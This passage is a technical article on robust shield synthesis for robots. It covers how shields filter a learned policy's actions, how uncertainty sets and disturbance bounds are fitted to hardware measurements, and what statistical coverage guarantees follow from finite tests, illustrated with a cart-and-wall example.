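# Robust shield synthesis for robots under bounded disturbances and model error

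## What a robust shield is, and how a shield built on a simulator can fail on a robot

A shield checks every action a robot's control policy proposes and blocks or replaces those it cannot show to be safe. The policy, the program that decides what the robot does next, is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), and nobody can tell from its weights whether it will ever drive the robot into a wall. The shield's check needs a statement of what must never happen and a model that predicts where each action leads, but it does not depend on how the policy works.

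The model is usually a simulator or a set of equations, and no real robot follows it exactly. A shield computed from the simulator alone can therefore allow an action that is safe in simulation but causes a collision on the real robot. To prevent this, engineers specify a set of possible differences between the model and the robot, then compute a robust shield that allows an action only if it is safe under every difference in the set.

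### Where a shield sits

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning, building on an earlier proposal to attach a safety component to a running system. The paper describes two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield comes before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A post-posed shield sits between the policy and the robot, forwarding the chosen action if it is safe and replacing it with a safe one if it is not. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that has finished training, because the policy does not have to change. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, classes shielding as runtime enforcement, a method that acts while the system runs.

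A shield can check actions other than motor commands. The filter in *Shield-Loco* (2026) edits the points where a four-legged Unitree Go2 will place its feet, and a walking policy then tracks those points at 50 Hz. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the filters run at 200 Hz behind a 20 Hz planner, which gives ten checks per plan. The shield's model has to predict the behavior of everything between the shield and the motors, such as a tracking policy or a motor driver.

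### What a shield enforces

The simplest safety specification is a failure set, a list or region of states that the robot must never enter. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this set with a function that is negative exactly on the forbidden states, such as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. In the paper's quadruped simulation, the robot fails when a monitored corner of its torso comes within 0.10 m of the ground.

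Some rules, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", depend on history as well as on the present state. Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "at the next step" and "until". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety formula as one where every run that violates it begins with a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. "Never hit the wall" meets this condition, but "reach the charger eventually" does not, because the robot may still arrive after any finite delay.

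Every safety formula has a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. The shield runs this automaton alongside the robot and treats the pair (robot state, automaton state) as a single state. The temporal rule then becomes a failure set again, consisting of the pairs in which the automaton has accepted.

A shield must also intervene before a violation becomes unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so forbidding only the edge is not enough. Alshiekh and colleagues model this as a game between the controller and its environment. The game combines the specification automaton with an abstraction, a simpler model whose possible behaviours include those of the real system. They compute all states from which the controller can stay safe forever, and the shield disables every action that could lead out of those states.

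Their running example is a 100-litre water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. With the largest inflow and no outflow, three seconds add 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres could reach 99, the highest level that the automaton counts as safe.

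The tank's shield already holds for a range of flows, so Alshiekh and colleagues had a form of robustness from the start, but they took the range as given. If the real valve let in 2.5 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5 and the tank would overflow. Their proof does not cover that case, because the controller wins the game as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out. This choice is deliberate, since no controller can guarantee safety in an environment it has no description of, but it means the guarantee depends entirely on the abstraction covering what the real environment does.

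### A cart that a nominal shield sends into a wall

The nominal model is the simulator or the equations used to predict the robot's behavior, without any error term. The model error, or residual, is the difference between what the robot does next and what the nominal model predicts. The example of a cart shows how a small model error can cause a failure even when the calculation is correct.

A cart is 0.6 m from a wall and moves towards it at 1.5 m/s. Its controller selects an action every 0.1 s, and it can brake at 4 m/s². The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A nominal shield predicts that at the end of the step the cart will be moving at 1.7 m/s with 0.44 m left. It then checks whether the backup policy, here full braking, could still stop the cart before the wall. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 0.36 m. That leaves 8 cm to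 spare, so the shield allows the acceleration.

Now suppose that the real acceleration is always 1 m/s² higher than the commanded one, as it would be on a floor that slopes down towards the wall by about six degrees. The cart accelerates at 3 m/s², reaches 1.8 m/s and has 0.435 m left. At the next decision the shield measures the true state and brakes, but the slope reduces the cart's deceleration to 3 m/s². Stopping takes 0.54 m, so the cart hits the wall at about 0.79 m/s.

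The crash is mostly due to the weakened braking. If the brakes had still delivered 4 m/s², the cart would have stopped from 1.8 m/s in 0.405 m, 3 cm short of the wall. A shield that allows for error in the proposed action but assumes a perfect backup policy would therefore have approved the same action, and the cart would still have crashed.

### The robust guarantee

To cover such errors, engineers add an unknown input to the model. Oh and colleagues write the next state as

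$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t), \qquad d_t \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control input and $d_t$ the disturbance, which stands for outside forces and for model error alike. The set $\mathcal{D}$ is the uncertainty set, and the number or function that fixes its size is the disturbance bound. For the cart, $\mathcal{D}$ could hold all extra accelerations between −1 and +1 m/s², with a bound of 1. In other methods the uncertainty set contains physical parameters, such as masses, or transition probabilities.

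When the model includes a disturbance, an action leads to a set of possible states rather than a single predicted state. This reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time, and the sequence of these sets over several steps is called a reachable tube. If the cart's command is 2 m/s² and the error stays constant over the step, the speed after 0.1 s is between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s and the remaining distance is between 0.435 and 0.445 m. The nominal prediction is in the middle of each range.

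The robust safe set contains every state from which some control strategy avoids failure forever, whatever the disturbance does within its bound. Oh and colleagues define the largest such set as

$$\Omega^{*} = \{\, x \;:\; \exists\, \pi^{u}\ \ \forall\, \pi^{d}\ \ \forall\, t \ge 0,\ \ x_t \notin \mathcal{F} \,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the failure set, $\pi^{u}$ is a control strategy, $\pi^{d}$ is a rule that picks a disturbance from $\mathcal{D}$ in each state, and $x_t$ is the state that $\pi^{u}$ and $\pi^{d}$ produce at time $t$, starting from $x$. The condition holds if a single control strategy keeps the robot outside the failure set at every time, for every disturbance in $\mathcal{D}$.

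The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because a robust guarantee requires the strategy to be fixed before the disturbance is known. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with 5 cm of clearance on each side. In one step, a gust pushes it 10 cm to the left or right, and the robot can shift itself by up to 10 cm in the same step. For every gust there is a shift that cancels it, so the robot is safe under the weaker statement, in which the quantifiers are exchanged. But it does not meet the robust guarantee, because whichever shift it chooses before it knows the gust, at least one of the two gusts would push it into a wall.

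The shield passes a proposed action if every state the action could lead to, under any disturbance in $\mathcal{D}$, lies in the robust safe set. Otherwise it applies the backup policy. A robot that starts inside the set is therefore still inside after one step, so a safe action is again available, and the same argument applies to each later step. Oh and colleagues also describe a version that replaces a rejected action with the closest one that meets a safety constraint.

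For the cart, the worst disturbance is a constant +1 m/s², because extra forward acceleration always makes the cart faster and brings it closer to the wall. A state is in the robust safe set if the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance at a deceleration of 3 m/s². The table shows this check for the two commands.

| Command | Extra acceleration | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Stopping distance | Outcome |
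|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | none | 1.7 m/s | 0.440 m | 0.361 m | Stops |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1.8 m/s | 0.435 m | 0.540 m | Hits the wall |
| Coast | 1 m/s² | 1.6 m/s | 0.445 m | 0.427 m | Stops |

The robust shield blocks the acceleration and allows coasting. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same check for a train that must stop before a given point on the track. The check adds the distance covered during one control cycle to the distance needed to brake afterwards, and compares the sum with the distance available. In the nominal version, the cart's sum is 0.52 m, less than the 0.6 m available. The paper's second version separates the commanded acceleration from the actual one. It uses an upper bound on the error to calculate the first distance and the weakest guaranteed braking to calculate the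 second. With the cart's numbers, the sum rises to 0.705 m for accelerating, which is too much, and to 0.582 m for coasting, which fits.

A shield's margin is the extra room it keeps to account for the whole uncertainty set. The margin reduces permissiveness, which is how many states and actions the shield allows. On a level floor, the robust shield would have stopped the cart from accelerating even though it could have done so safely. A shield is conservative when it excludes states or actions that would have been safe on the real robot, and this conservatism grows with the bound.

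The guarantee holds only if the real error stays in the uncertainty set. Oh and colleagues present this set and the other modelling assumptions as the operating conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold. Outside those conditions, it can fail immediately. If the cart's extra acceleration is 1.1 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s², the shield still allows coasting. The cart then has 0.4445 m left but needs 0.447 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.12 m/s. The collision results from the wrong bound, even though the proof is correct. Choosing the set and fitting it to measurements is therefore as much a part of the safety case as computing the shield.

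When the model is probabilistic, the shield must keep the probability of violating the specification below a chosen threshold, even under the worst transition probabilities in the set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shielding methods typically assume the transition probabilities are known, which is seldom true. In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates from data could violate the safety requirement.

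### Why robots depart from their models

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the physical causes of mismatch between simulators and robots. Friction changes with speed and surface. Mass and inertia are hard to measure exactly, and a new payload changes both. Simulators simplify contact, which in reality can switch between sticking, slipping and separation. Motors respond with a lag and have dead zones and backlash, and a drained battery lowers the torque they can deliver. Communication adds latency, and with a 50 ms delay, a cart moving at 1.5 m/s travels 7.5 cm before the brakes act. Sensors add noise and drift, so the state the shield checks may differ from the robot's actual state.

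Actuators alone can produce a large error. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) compared a highly geared servo joint with its simulated reference over five trials. Under the factory controller, the joint deviated from the reference by an average of 0.049 radians, nearly three degrees. A controller designed to make the motor behave like the simulated one reduced this to 0.0026 radians. Better low-level control can reduce the error a shield has to cover, though some error remained in this test.

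Success in simulation is a poor measure of how often a robot will do something unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, tested the same three policies in matched scenes in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, with 30 runs for each of twelve combinations. Task success was strongly correlated between simulation and hardware (r = 0.91), but the rate of safety violations was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09). Twelve combinations are few and the policies had no shield, so the result does not measure how shields fail. It supports the warning in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) that a policy can still succeed at its task on hardware while relying on an invalid safety assumption from simulation.

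Shields can also behave differently on hardware than in simulation. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), the filter held the robot back at a constraint only in the hardware trials. The simulation used exact geometry and joint positions, whereas on hardware the robot estimated the position of the equipment and its measured pose lagged behind the commanded one. The study suggests these differences, along with variation in how the operator moved, as possible causes.

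A shield can also fail with an exact model if it intervenes too late. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) simulated a car-like robot with an exact model and perfect knowledge of its state. The baseline filter kept only 5 to 11 of 100 runs safe, because it acted at discrete time steps and intervened too late. Expanding the unsafe region so that the filter acted one step earlier raised this to between 67 and 89. The cart's shield avoids this mistake by checking the state at the end of the 0.1 s step rather than the beginning.

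There is some direct evidence that shields help on real robots. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a Hello Robot Stretch 2 drove through an indoor space for 18 episodes with its shield on and had no collisions. With the shield off, 27.8% of episodes ended in a collision. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. Eighteen episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, and the study's guarantee depends on properly calibrated safety sensors. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a ground robot with a filter completed all ten of its obstacle courses without colliding, although its computed safety value at times fell slightly below zero, possibly because of model mismatch or measurement noise. The study attributes the lack of collisions to the filter's quick response and to the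 safety margin created by treating obstacles as larger than they are.

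## Choosing an uncertainty set and fitting it to hardware measurements

The example supplied the bound of 1 m/s² used by the cart's shield. On a real robot, engineers have to work out the bound from measurements. They first have to decide what it describes, which could be an extra acceleration, a wrong mass or an error in the measured speed, because a shield can only cover errors that its uncertainty set can represent.

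### Forms the set can take

The simplest choice adds a disturbance to the nominal prediction, so that the next state is $f(x_t, u_t) + d_t$. If each component of $d_t$ has its own interval, the set is a box. A more flexible shape is the zonotope,

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \lambda_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \lambda_i \le 1 \,\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the center and the vectors $g_i$, called generators, are the directions in which the error can extend. A box is a zonotope whose generators point along the axes.

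Directions other than the coordinate axes let the uncertainty set fit the cart's errors more tightly. An acceleration error of up to 1 m/s², constant over a 0.1 s step, changes the speed by up to 0.1 m/s and the distance to the wall by up to 5 mm. A cart that is faster than predicted is also closer to the wall than predicted. A zonotope with one slanted generator contains exactly the possible pairs of speed and distance errors. The smallest box around these pairs also includes cases where the cart is faster but farther from the wall than predicted, which no such acceleration error could produce.

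Zonotopes also require little computation. A program combines two independent errors by joining their lists of generators, and it passes an error through a linear model by multiplying each generator by a matrix. Describing the same set by its faces takes much more computation, since a zonotope with 20 generators in six dimensions can have 31,008 faces.

An additive set has the same size everywhere, so when the error depends on what the robot is doing, the set is sometimes larger than necessary. If the cart's brakes deliver 10% less than commanded, the error is 0.4 m/s² at full braking and zero when coasting, but a constant bound has to be 0.4 m/s² in both cases. A state-dependent bound follows the error more closely. One way to get such a bound is to put the disturbance inside the equations. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical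 Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) gives an example in which a disturbance changes the coefficient of a squared state, so its effect grows with that state.

Parameter intervals suit errors with a known physical source. In the same paper's model of a car brake, the piston area and the delay of the hydraulic unit can vary within bounded sets, so a single analysis covers every permitted combination of parts. However, using parameter intervals assumes the equations have the right form.

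This assumption causes problems in set-membership identification, an older method that takes an error bound as given and computes all parameter values consistent with the measurements. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) cites earlier work on real robot arms in which the method frequently found no consistent values, so engineers had to raise the assumed errors by hand. Even when the method finds consistent values, it narrows the range of a constant parameter and does not bound a quantity that keeps changing.

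Measurement error needs its own term, $v_t$, in the output equation $y_t = g(x_t, u_t) + v_t$, where $y_t$ is the measured output. Sensor noise does not move the robot, but if engineers count it as a disturbance, the model adds it to the robot's motion at every step, and the reachable sets grow much faster than the real error.

For models with random transitions, the set consists of intervals on the transition probabilities, which engineers usually estimate from counts.

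| Form of the set | How it enters the model | Computation it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive disturbance in a box or zonotope | Added to the predicted next state | Reachable sets; games against a disturbance | Variation with speed, load or command |
| Parameter intervals | Replace a fixed mass, delay or friction value | Analysis of many hardware variants at once | Effects that the equations leave out |
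| State-dependent residual bound | Size of the disturbance is a function of state and action | Grids and online checks that can look the bound up | Errors in regions with little data |
| Measurement error | Added to the output | Shields that act on estimated states | Errors in the motion itself |
| Intervals on transition probabilities | Replace each single probability | Finite models with a permitted risk of failure | Outcomes that the model rules out entirely |

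Most real models combine several of these forms. For instance, an arm model may have an additive disturbance on each joint's acceleration and a separate error on each measured angle.

### Which relation lets a proof carry over

A proof about the model holds for the robot only if the model covers the robot's behavior in a suitable sense. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares three definitions of this coverage, which differ in how much of the behavior the model must reproduce.

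Reachset conformance is weaker than trace conformance and simulation conformance. It requires every output the robot can produce at a given time to lie in the model's reachable set for that time. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each whole sequence of outputs with one sequence of disturbances. Simulation conformance also requires the model to reproduce the sequence of internal states.

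The paper illustrates the difference between the two weaker relations with a pendulum at rest. A single disturbance shifts the angle by either $+a$ or $-a$ at the first step, and the angle then stays there, so the reachable set is $\{-a, a\}$ at each of the next two steps. A robot that swings from $+a$ to $-a$ is inside the reachable set at both steps, so the model is reachset-conformant to it, but the model cannot produce that swing.

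Each relation preserves different properties:

- Reachset conformance preserves safety. If the model cannot reach an output, neither can the robot.
- Trace conformance also preserves temporal-logic rules about outputs, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds.
- Simulation conformance also preserves properties of states that the outputs do not show.

Liu and colleagues defend reachset conformance, the weakest relation, on the ground that many verification problems, including collision avoidance, depend only on what the system can reach. Which relation a shield needs depends on how it checks safety. A shield that plans an emergency stop and checks that the whole reachable tube misses the obstacle needs reachset conformance over the length of the stop. A shield built on a robust safe set needs the next state to lie in the predicted set, whatever state the robot is in now.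 Simulation conformance covers this condition on single transitions. A reachset fit can also meet it if the tests start from each measured state and the outputs include every state variable the shield uses, since a model fitted only to positions, for example, guarantees nothing about speeds.

Stronger conformance relations do not always require much larger uncertainty sets. For a simulated quadrotor, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff found that sets fitted for trace conformance were about 1% larger in each output dimension than sets fitted for reachset conformance. The trace-conformant model reproduced 97% of the unseen output sequences, while the reachset-conformant model reproduced none. Sets fitted for simulation conformance were 67% larger. Simulation conformance also requires measurements of the full state, and if those are noisy, the guarantee applies to the measured values and not to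 the true ones.

### Finding the smallest set that contains the data

Reachset-conformant identification fits the uncertainty set to recorded tests. A test case consists of a starting state, a sequence of inputs and the outputs that the robot produced. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the robot through many test cases and record them.
2. Simulate each test case with the nominal model and subtract the predicted outputs from the measured ones.
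3. Choose where the disturbance and the measurement error enter the model, and in which directions they can extend.
4. Find the sizes that make the reachable sets as small as possible while every measurement stays inside.

Liu and colleagues write the last step as

$$\min_{\mathcal{P}} \; \sum_{m} \int_0^{t^*} \big\| \mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t) \big\| \, dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_m(t) \in \mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t) \;\; \text{for all } m \text{ and } t.$$

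Here $\mathcal{P}$ contains the unknown model parameters and set sizes, $y_m(t)$ is the output measured in test $m$, and $\mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)$ is the model's reachable set for the same test. The norm adds the side lengths of the smallest box around the set. The problem minimizes the size of the reachable sets rather than the size of the disturbance, because a small disturbance where the model is sensitive can enlarge the reachable sets more than a large one elsewhere.

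In general this problem is hard, since every test has its own reachable sets and these depend on the unknowns in complicated ways. For a linear system it becomes much simpler. Suppose that

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + E w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + D u_k + F v_k,$$

with $w_k$ in a disturbance set $\mathcal{W}$ and $v_k$ in a measurement-error set $\mathcal{V}$. The effects of the inputs and of the errors then simply add up. After subtracting the nominal output, what remains at step $k$ lies in

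$$\mathcal{R}_a[k] = \bigoplus_{i=0}^{k-1} C A^{i} E\, \mathcal{W} \;\oplus\; F \mathcal{V},$$

where $\oplus$ forms all sums of one element from each set. This set is the same for every test, whatever its inputs and starting state. Engineers can therefore pool the deviations of all tests at step $k$ and ask for a single set that contains them.

If $\mathcal{W}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ are zonotopes with fixed generator directions, the only unknowns are their centers and the lengths of their generators. The side lengths of $\mathcal{R}_a[k]$ are weighted sums of the generator lengths, and changing these lengths moves its faces in or out without rotating them. The objective and constraints are therefore linear in the unknowns, so the fit is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many variables.

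Suppose engineers record the cart's speed over ten steps of 0.1 s in many runs. The largest deviation from the nominal speed is 0.05 m/s after one step and grows by 0.03 m/s with each further step, reaching 0.32 m/s after ten. With a disturbance of at most $\alpha_w$ and a measurement error of at most $\alpha_v$, the model allows a deviation of $0.1\,k\,\alpha_w + \alpha_v$ after $k$ steps. The smallest sets that cover the data have $\alpha_w = 0.3$ m/s² and $\alpha_v = 0.02$ m/s. Without a measurement-error term, the disturbance bound would have to be 0.5 m/s² to cover the deviation after the first step, and the shield would be designed for a much larger disturbance than occurred in the runs.

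*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* by Lützow and Althoff (2024) extends the method to nonlinear models. They linearize the model along the path it predicts for each test, so that the effect of each disturbance on each later output becomes a matrix. The fit is again a linear program, which Lützow, Urbano and colleagues give in essentially this form:

$$\min_{\alpha, \beta} \; \gamma^{\top} \alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \ge 0, \quad \big|\beta^{(m)}_{k,i}\big| \le \alpha, \quad y^{(m)}_{a,k} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \bar{D}^{(m)}_{k,i}\, G\, \beta^{(m)}_{k,i}.$$

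The vector $\alpha$ holds the generator lengths, and $\gamma$ weights each length by how much it enlarges the reachable sets. The columns of $G$ are the generator directions, now for disturbances and measurement errors together. The matrix $\bar{D}^{(m)}_{k,i}$ maps an error at step $i$ to its effect on the output at step $k$. The last condition requires that some error history $\beta$ explain the deviation $y^{(m)}_{a,k}$ measured at step $k$ of test $m$, and the middle condition makes the set large enough to contain that history.

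In this program, each time step may have a different history. Requiring one history to account for all steps of a test gives trace conformance. That version has fewer variables, and for the quadrotor with 200 tests of 20 steps, solving it took about 5 seconds instead of 98.

The fit can go wrong in three ways that engineers can check for:

- The program has no solution if the chosen directions cannot explain a measurement. In the pendulum model, this happens under simulation conformance if no disturbance acts on the angle and the measured angle does not match the measured speed.
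- Linearization introduces an error of its own. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff add a set that compensates for it. Without this set, their simulation-conformant quadrotor model covered about 90% of cases when disturbances were small but only 70% when they were large. With it, coverage of unseen tests was about 96%, and the sets were between 7% and 30% larger.
- A method for computing reachable sets may return sets that are too large. If engineers fit with such a method and later verify with a more exact one, a measurement that was inside during the fit can end up outside. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the method used for verification to be at least as generous as the one used for fitting.

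### Results on robot arms and a brake

Liu and colleagues applied the method to a Schunk LWA-4P, a six-joint arm with a 4 ms control cycle. They recorded 33 minutes of motion and started a new test case at every sample, which gave 497,880 test cases per joint. They fitted disturbance sets for six nominal models that differed in whether they included the communication delay and the observer (the filter that estimates joint speed).

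Adding the delay and observer to a nominal model that had only the joint dynamics greatly reduced the fitted uncertainty. For the first joint, the fitting objective, which measures the size of the reachable sets, fell from 0.0322 to 0.0022, and the fitted disturbance on the joint's acceleration fell from 2.20 to 0.76 rad/s². Much of the disturbance fitted with the simpler model was the effect of a delay of a few milliseconds that the model left out.

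Both models contained all the recorded data, but only the better one was safe to design with. When Liu and colleagues tuned a controller using the models that omitted delay, the optimization produced high gains that made the real arm unstable. Reachset conformance does not preserve stability, and the recorded tests had not excited the motions that the new controller caused. The same caution applies to a shield's backup policy, because a model fitted to tests with few emergency stops is weak evidence of how the arm behaves during one.

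For a model with delay but no observer, a validation run produced measurements outside the fitted sets on two joints. The refit, which also retuned the controller, raised the acceleration disturbance bound from 3.17 to 4.08 rad/s² on the fifth joint and from 4.71 to 6.59 rad/s² on the sixth. The model with both delay and an observer needed no correction.

The fit also depends on the estimate of the starting state. Liu and colleagues estimated the starting speeds with a filter that also uses later measurements, because this gave smaller disturbances than using the speed observed during the run. A shield cannot use later measurements, so its model must cover the extra error in the speed estimate it uses while running.

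Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff used published measurements from a larger industrial arm, the KUKA KR300 R2500. They fitted seven generator lengths to 200 half-second windows, and the trace-conformant model covered about 98% of unseen windows. All the windows came from the same 34 trajectories, so this figure applies to other parts of the same motions, not to new tasks. Joint friction changes so steeply near zero speed that the computed bound on linearization error for the simulation-conformant model grew without limit over several steps.

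In the brake study, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recorded eight stops on a test bench under different conditions, including wet and corroded disks. They fitted one model to six of the stops, and its reachable sets also contained the other two. They then doubled a gain in the pressure controller. In a new test, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the pressure rose faster than the fitted model allowed, and they had to enlarge the uncertainty set. A software update can thus invalidate a fitted bound even if no mechanical part has changed.

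### What a number of tests buys

An uncertainty set that contains every recorded measurement may not contain future ones. Lützow and Althoff note that a finite number of samples can check conformance but never prove it. Tests can, however, put an upper limit on the chance that a new test will produce measurements outside the set.

The easiest way to bound the chance of leaving the uncertainty set is to freeze the model and run fresh tests. If the true chance of leaving the set is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all stay inside is $(1-p)^n$. If all of them do, setting this expression to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper confidence bound, which is about 3% for 100 tests and 0.3% for 1,000.

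Engineers can also use the tests from which they fitted the set, but they have to pay for having fitted it. Scenario theory, a branch of statistics for optimization problems with sampled constraints, gives the price. Let $d$ be the number of fitted generator lengths, $n$ the number of tests and $\eta$ the probability that the model covers a new test. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff show that

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta] \ge 1 - \frac{d}{n+1}, \qquad \mathbb{P}(\eta \ge 1 - \epsilon) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n}{i} \epsilon^{i} (1-\epsilon)^{n-i}.$$

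The left bound is an average over possible data sets. The right bound gives the confidence that a particular fit leaves out at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new tests, and with $d = 1$ it is the same as the formula for fresh tests. The table shows the resulting 95% upper bounds on the chance of leaving the set.

| | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tests of a fixed model | 3% | 0.3% |
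| Same tests used to fit 5 lengths | 9% | 0.9% |
| Same tests used to fit 24 lengths | 31% | 3.2% |

A detailed uncertainty set therefore requires many tests. The KUKA model would have needed at least 24 lengths if every input had its own, so the study grouped the inputs into seven.

In simulation, coverage fell below the formulas' 99% confidence bound in five of 2,400 fits of the pendulum model, when up to 24 would have been acceptable. Fitting on all the data also gave steadier results than holding some back. With 200 quadrotor tests, the full fit guaranteed at least 90% coverage with 86% confidence, compared with 72% for a version that kept part of the data aside to rescale the set. Fresh tests, however, give a valid bound for any set, regardless of how engineers chose it.

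All these figures assume that the tests are independent and that deployment resembles them. The Schunk arm's 497,880 test cases overlap almost completely and come from half an hour on one machine, so 497,880 is not a valid value for $n$. Even separate tests are not fully independent if they are run in one afternoon, because they share a floor, a battery and a room temperature. If engineers design the tests to stress the robot, the bound applies to the chance of a departure under those conditions, which may be higher or lower than in daily use. The bound also does not cover states that the tests never visited.

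The probability also applies to only one test case. An hour of operation contains 7,200 half-second windows. If the error had a 0.3% chance of leaving the set in each window, it would do so in about 22 windows every hour. A departure doesn't necessarily cause a collision, since the robot may be far from any obstacle at the time. But the robust guarantee assumes that the error stays in the set at every step, and 1,000 tests without a departure are too few to support that assumption over an hour.

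### Combining models of separate parts

Engineers often test motors, brakes and grippers on separate benches before assembling the robot. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that reachset-conformant models of such parts combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole. This holds for parts connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, as long as the fed-back signal arrives at least one time step later.

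The proof takes the parts in the order that signals pass through them. If the model of the first part covers its real output, the model of the next part receives a set of inputs that includes the real one, and its output set again includes the real output. For feedback, the same argument applies from one time step to the next.

The statistical guarantee also extends to the model formed by combining the parts' models. The whole system can leave its predicted set only if at least one part leaves its own, so the chance of this is at most the sum of the parts' chances. With $n$ tests per part and $d_i$ fitted lengths for part $i$, the expected coverage is at least $1 - \sum_i d_i/(n+1)$. For three parts with five lengths and 1,000 tests each, the expected coverage is at least 98.5%. A single model of the whole system fitted with all 15 lengths has the same bound, but the combined model usually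 has larger reachable sets.

Each part's bench tests must resemble what the part experiences inside the robot, which is difficult to achieve. For example, a motor tested with smooth commands may receive abrupt ones when the shield intervenes.

The brake study demonstrates the method but has too few tests for a useful guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. Fitting six lengths to six stops gives an expected coverage of at least 14%. The version that combines a neural network for the hydraulics with a friction model fits 21 lengths to eight stops, so the formula gives no guarantee.

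### Outliers and safety factors

A single outlying measurement can enlarge the whole set, because the fit has to contain every point. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work on robot arms that excluded such outliers. Excluding them can keep the set smaller, but the model then no longer conforms to all of the robot's measured behavior, and the formulas above no longer apply without changes.

An engineer can instead keep the set small and count the outlier as a departure. If one of 100 fresh tests falls outside the set, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a departure rises from 3% to 4.7%. An engineer who deletes that test and reports 3% claims more than the data support. Deletion is easier to defend if the recording equipment caused the outlier rather than the robot. A lost message from a joint sensor does not justify deletion, because the shield will also have to cope with lost messages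 in operation.

Enlarging the fitted set by a safety factor cannot reduce its coverage, so any bound that held before still holds. However, engineers cannot calculate how much the bound improves without running new tests against the larger set. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend adding a margin, chosen by engineering judgement, as a temporary measure after a design change, and state that it carries no statistical guarantee until new measurements exist.

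The size of such a margin is hard to guess. After the change to the brake's pressure controller, the refit raised the bound on the pressure dynamics from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque error from 0.27 to 0.73. Multiplying every bound by 1.5 would have more than covered the first increase but fallen well short of the second, although a larger pressure term can make up for part of the shortfall in the torque term. Multiplying also leaves a bound at zero if the fit set it there, as it did for three of the six in this model, so engineers have to add a fixed amount to protect against errors in those places.

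## What measurements cannot show about untested states

The statistical bounds on a fitted uncertainty set apply only to situations that resemble the tests. A learned policy may take the robot outside those situations, for example to a higher speed or a sharper turn than any recorded in the tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that measurements alone cannot support a useful safety guarantee in such states. Engineers must also assume something about how the model error behaves away from the measurements.

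The proof concerns a certifier, a program that checks a fixed sequence of commands before the robot carries it out. Many learned policies produce commands in such sequences, known as action chunks. The certifier receives the nominal model, a finite set of measured one-step transitions, a bound on the measurement noise and the planned commands. It either returns a reachable tube or does not certify the plan. A tube is sound if it contains the robot's path for every model error that fits the data. If a sound tube misses every obstacle, the plan is safe.

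### Two robots that fit the same data

Suppose engineers have measured the cart's response at speeds of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, and it matched the nominal model each time. A planned sequence of commands takes the cart once through 1.7 m/s. Two carts could follow the nominal model exactly except at speeds close to 1.7 m/s. After a step that starts at 1.7 m/s, one would be $a$ m/s faster than under the nominal model and the other $a$ m/s slower.

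Both carts would have produced the same measurements, so the certifier, if it is deterministic, gives the same answer for both. The carts move identically until they reach 1.7 m/s, and one step later their speeds differ by $2a$. A sound tube must contain both speeds, so it must be at least $2a$ wide in speed. Over the following steps, the carts' positions also diverge. Since the data put no limit on $a$, no finite tube is sound for all such pairs of carts, and the certifier must decline or return a tube of infinite width.

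In general form, the two model errors are

$$r^{(\pm)}(z) = r_0(z) \pm a\,\phi(z)\,e_k,$$

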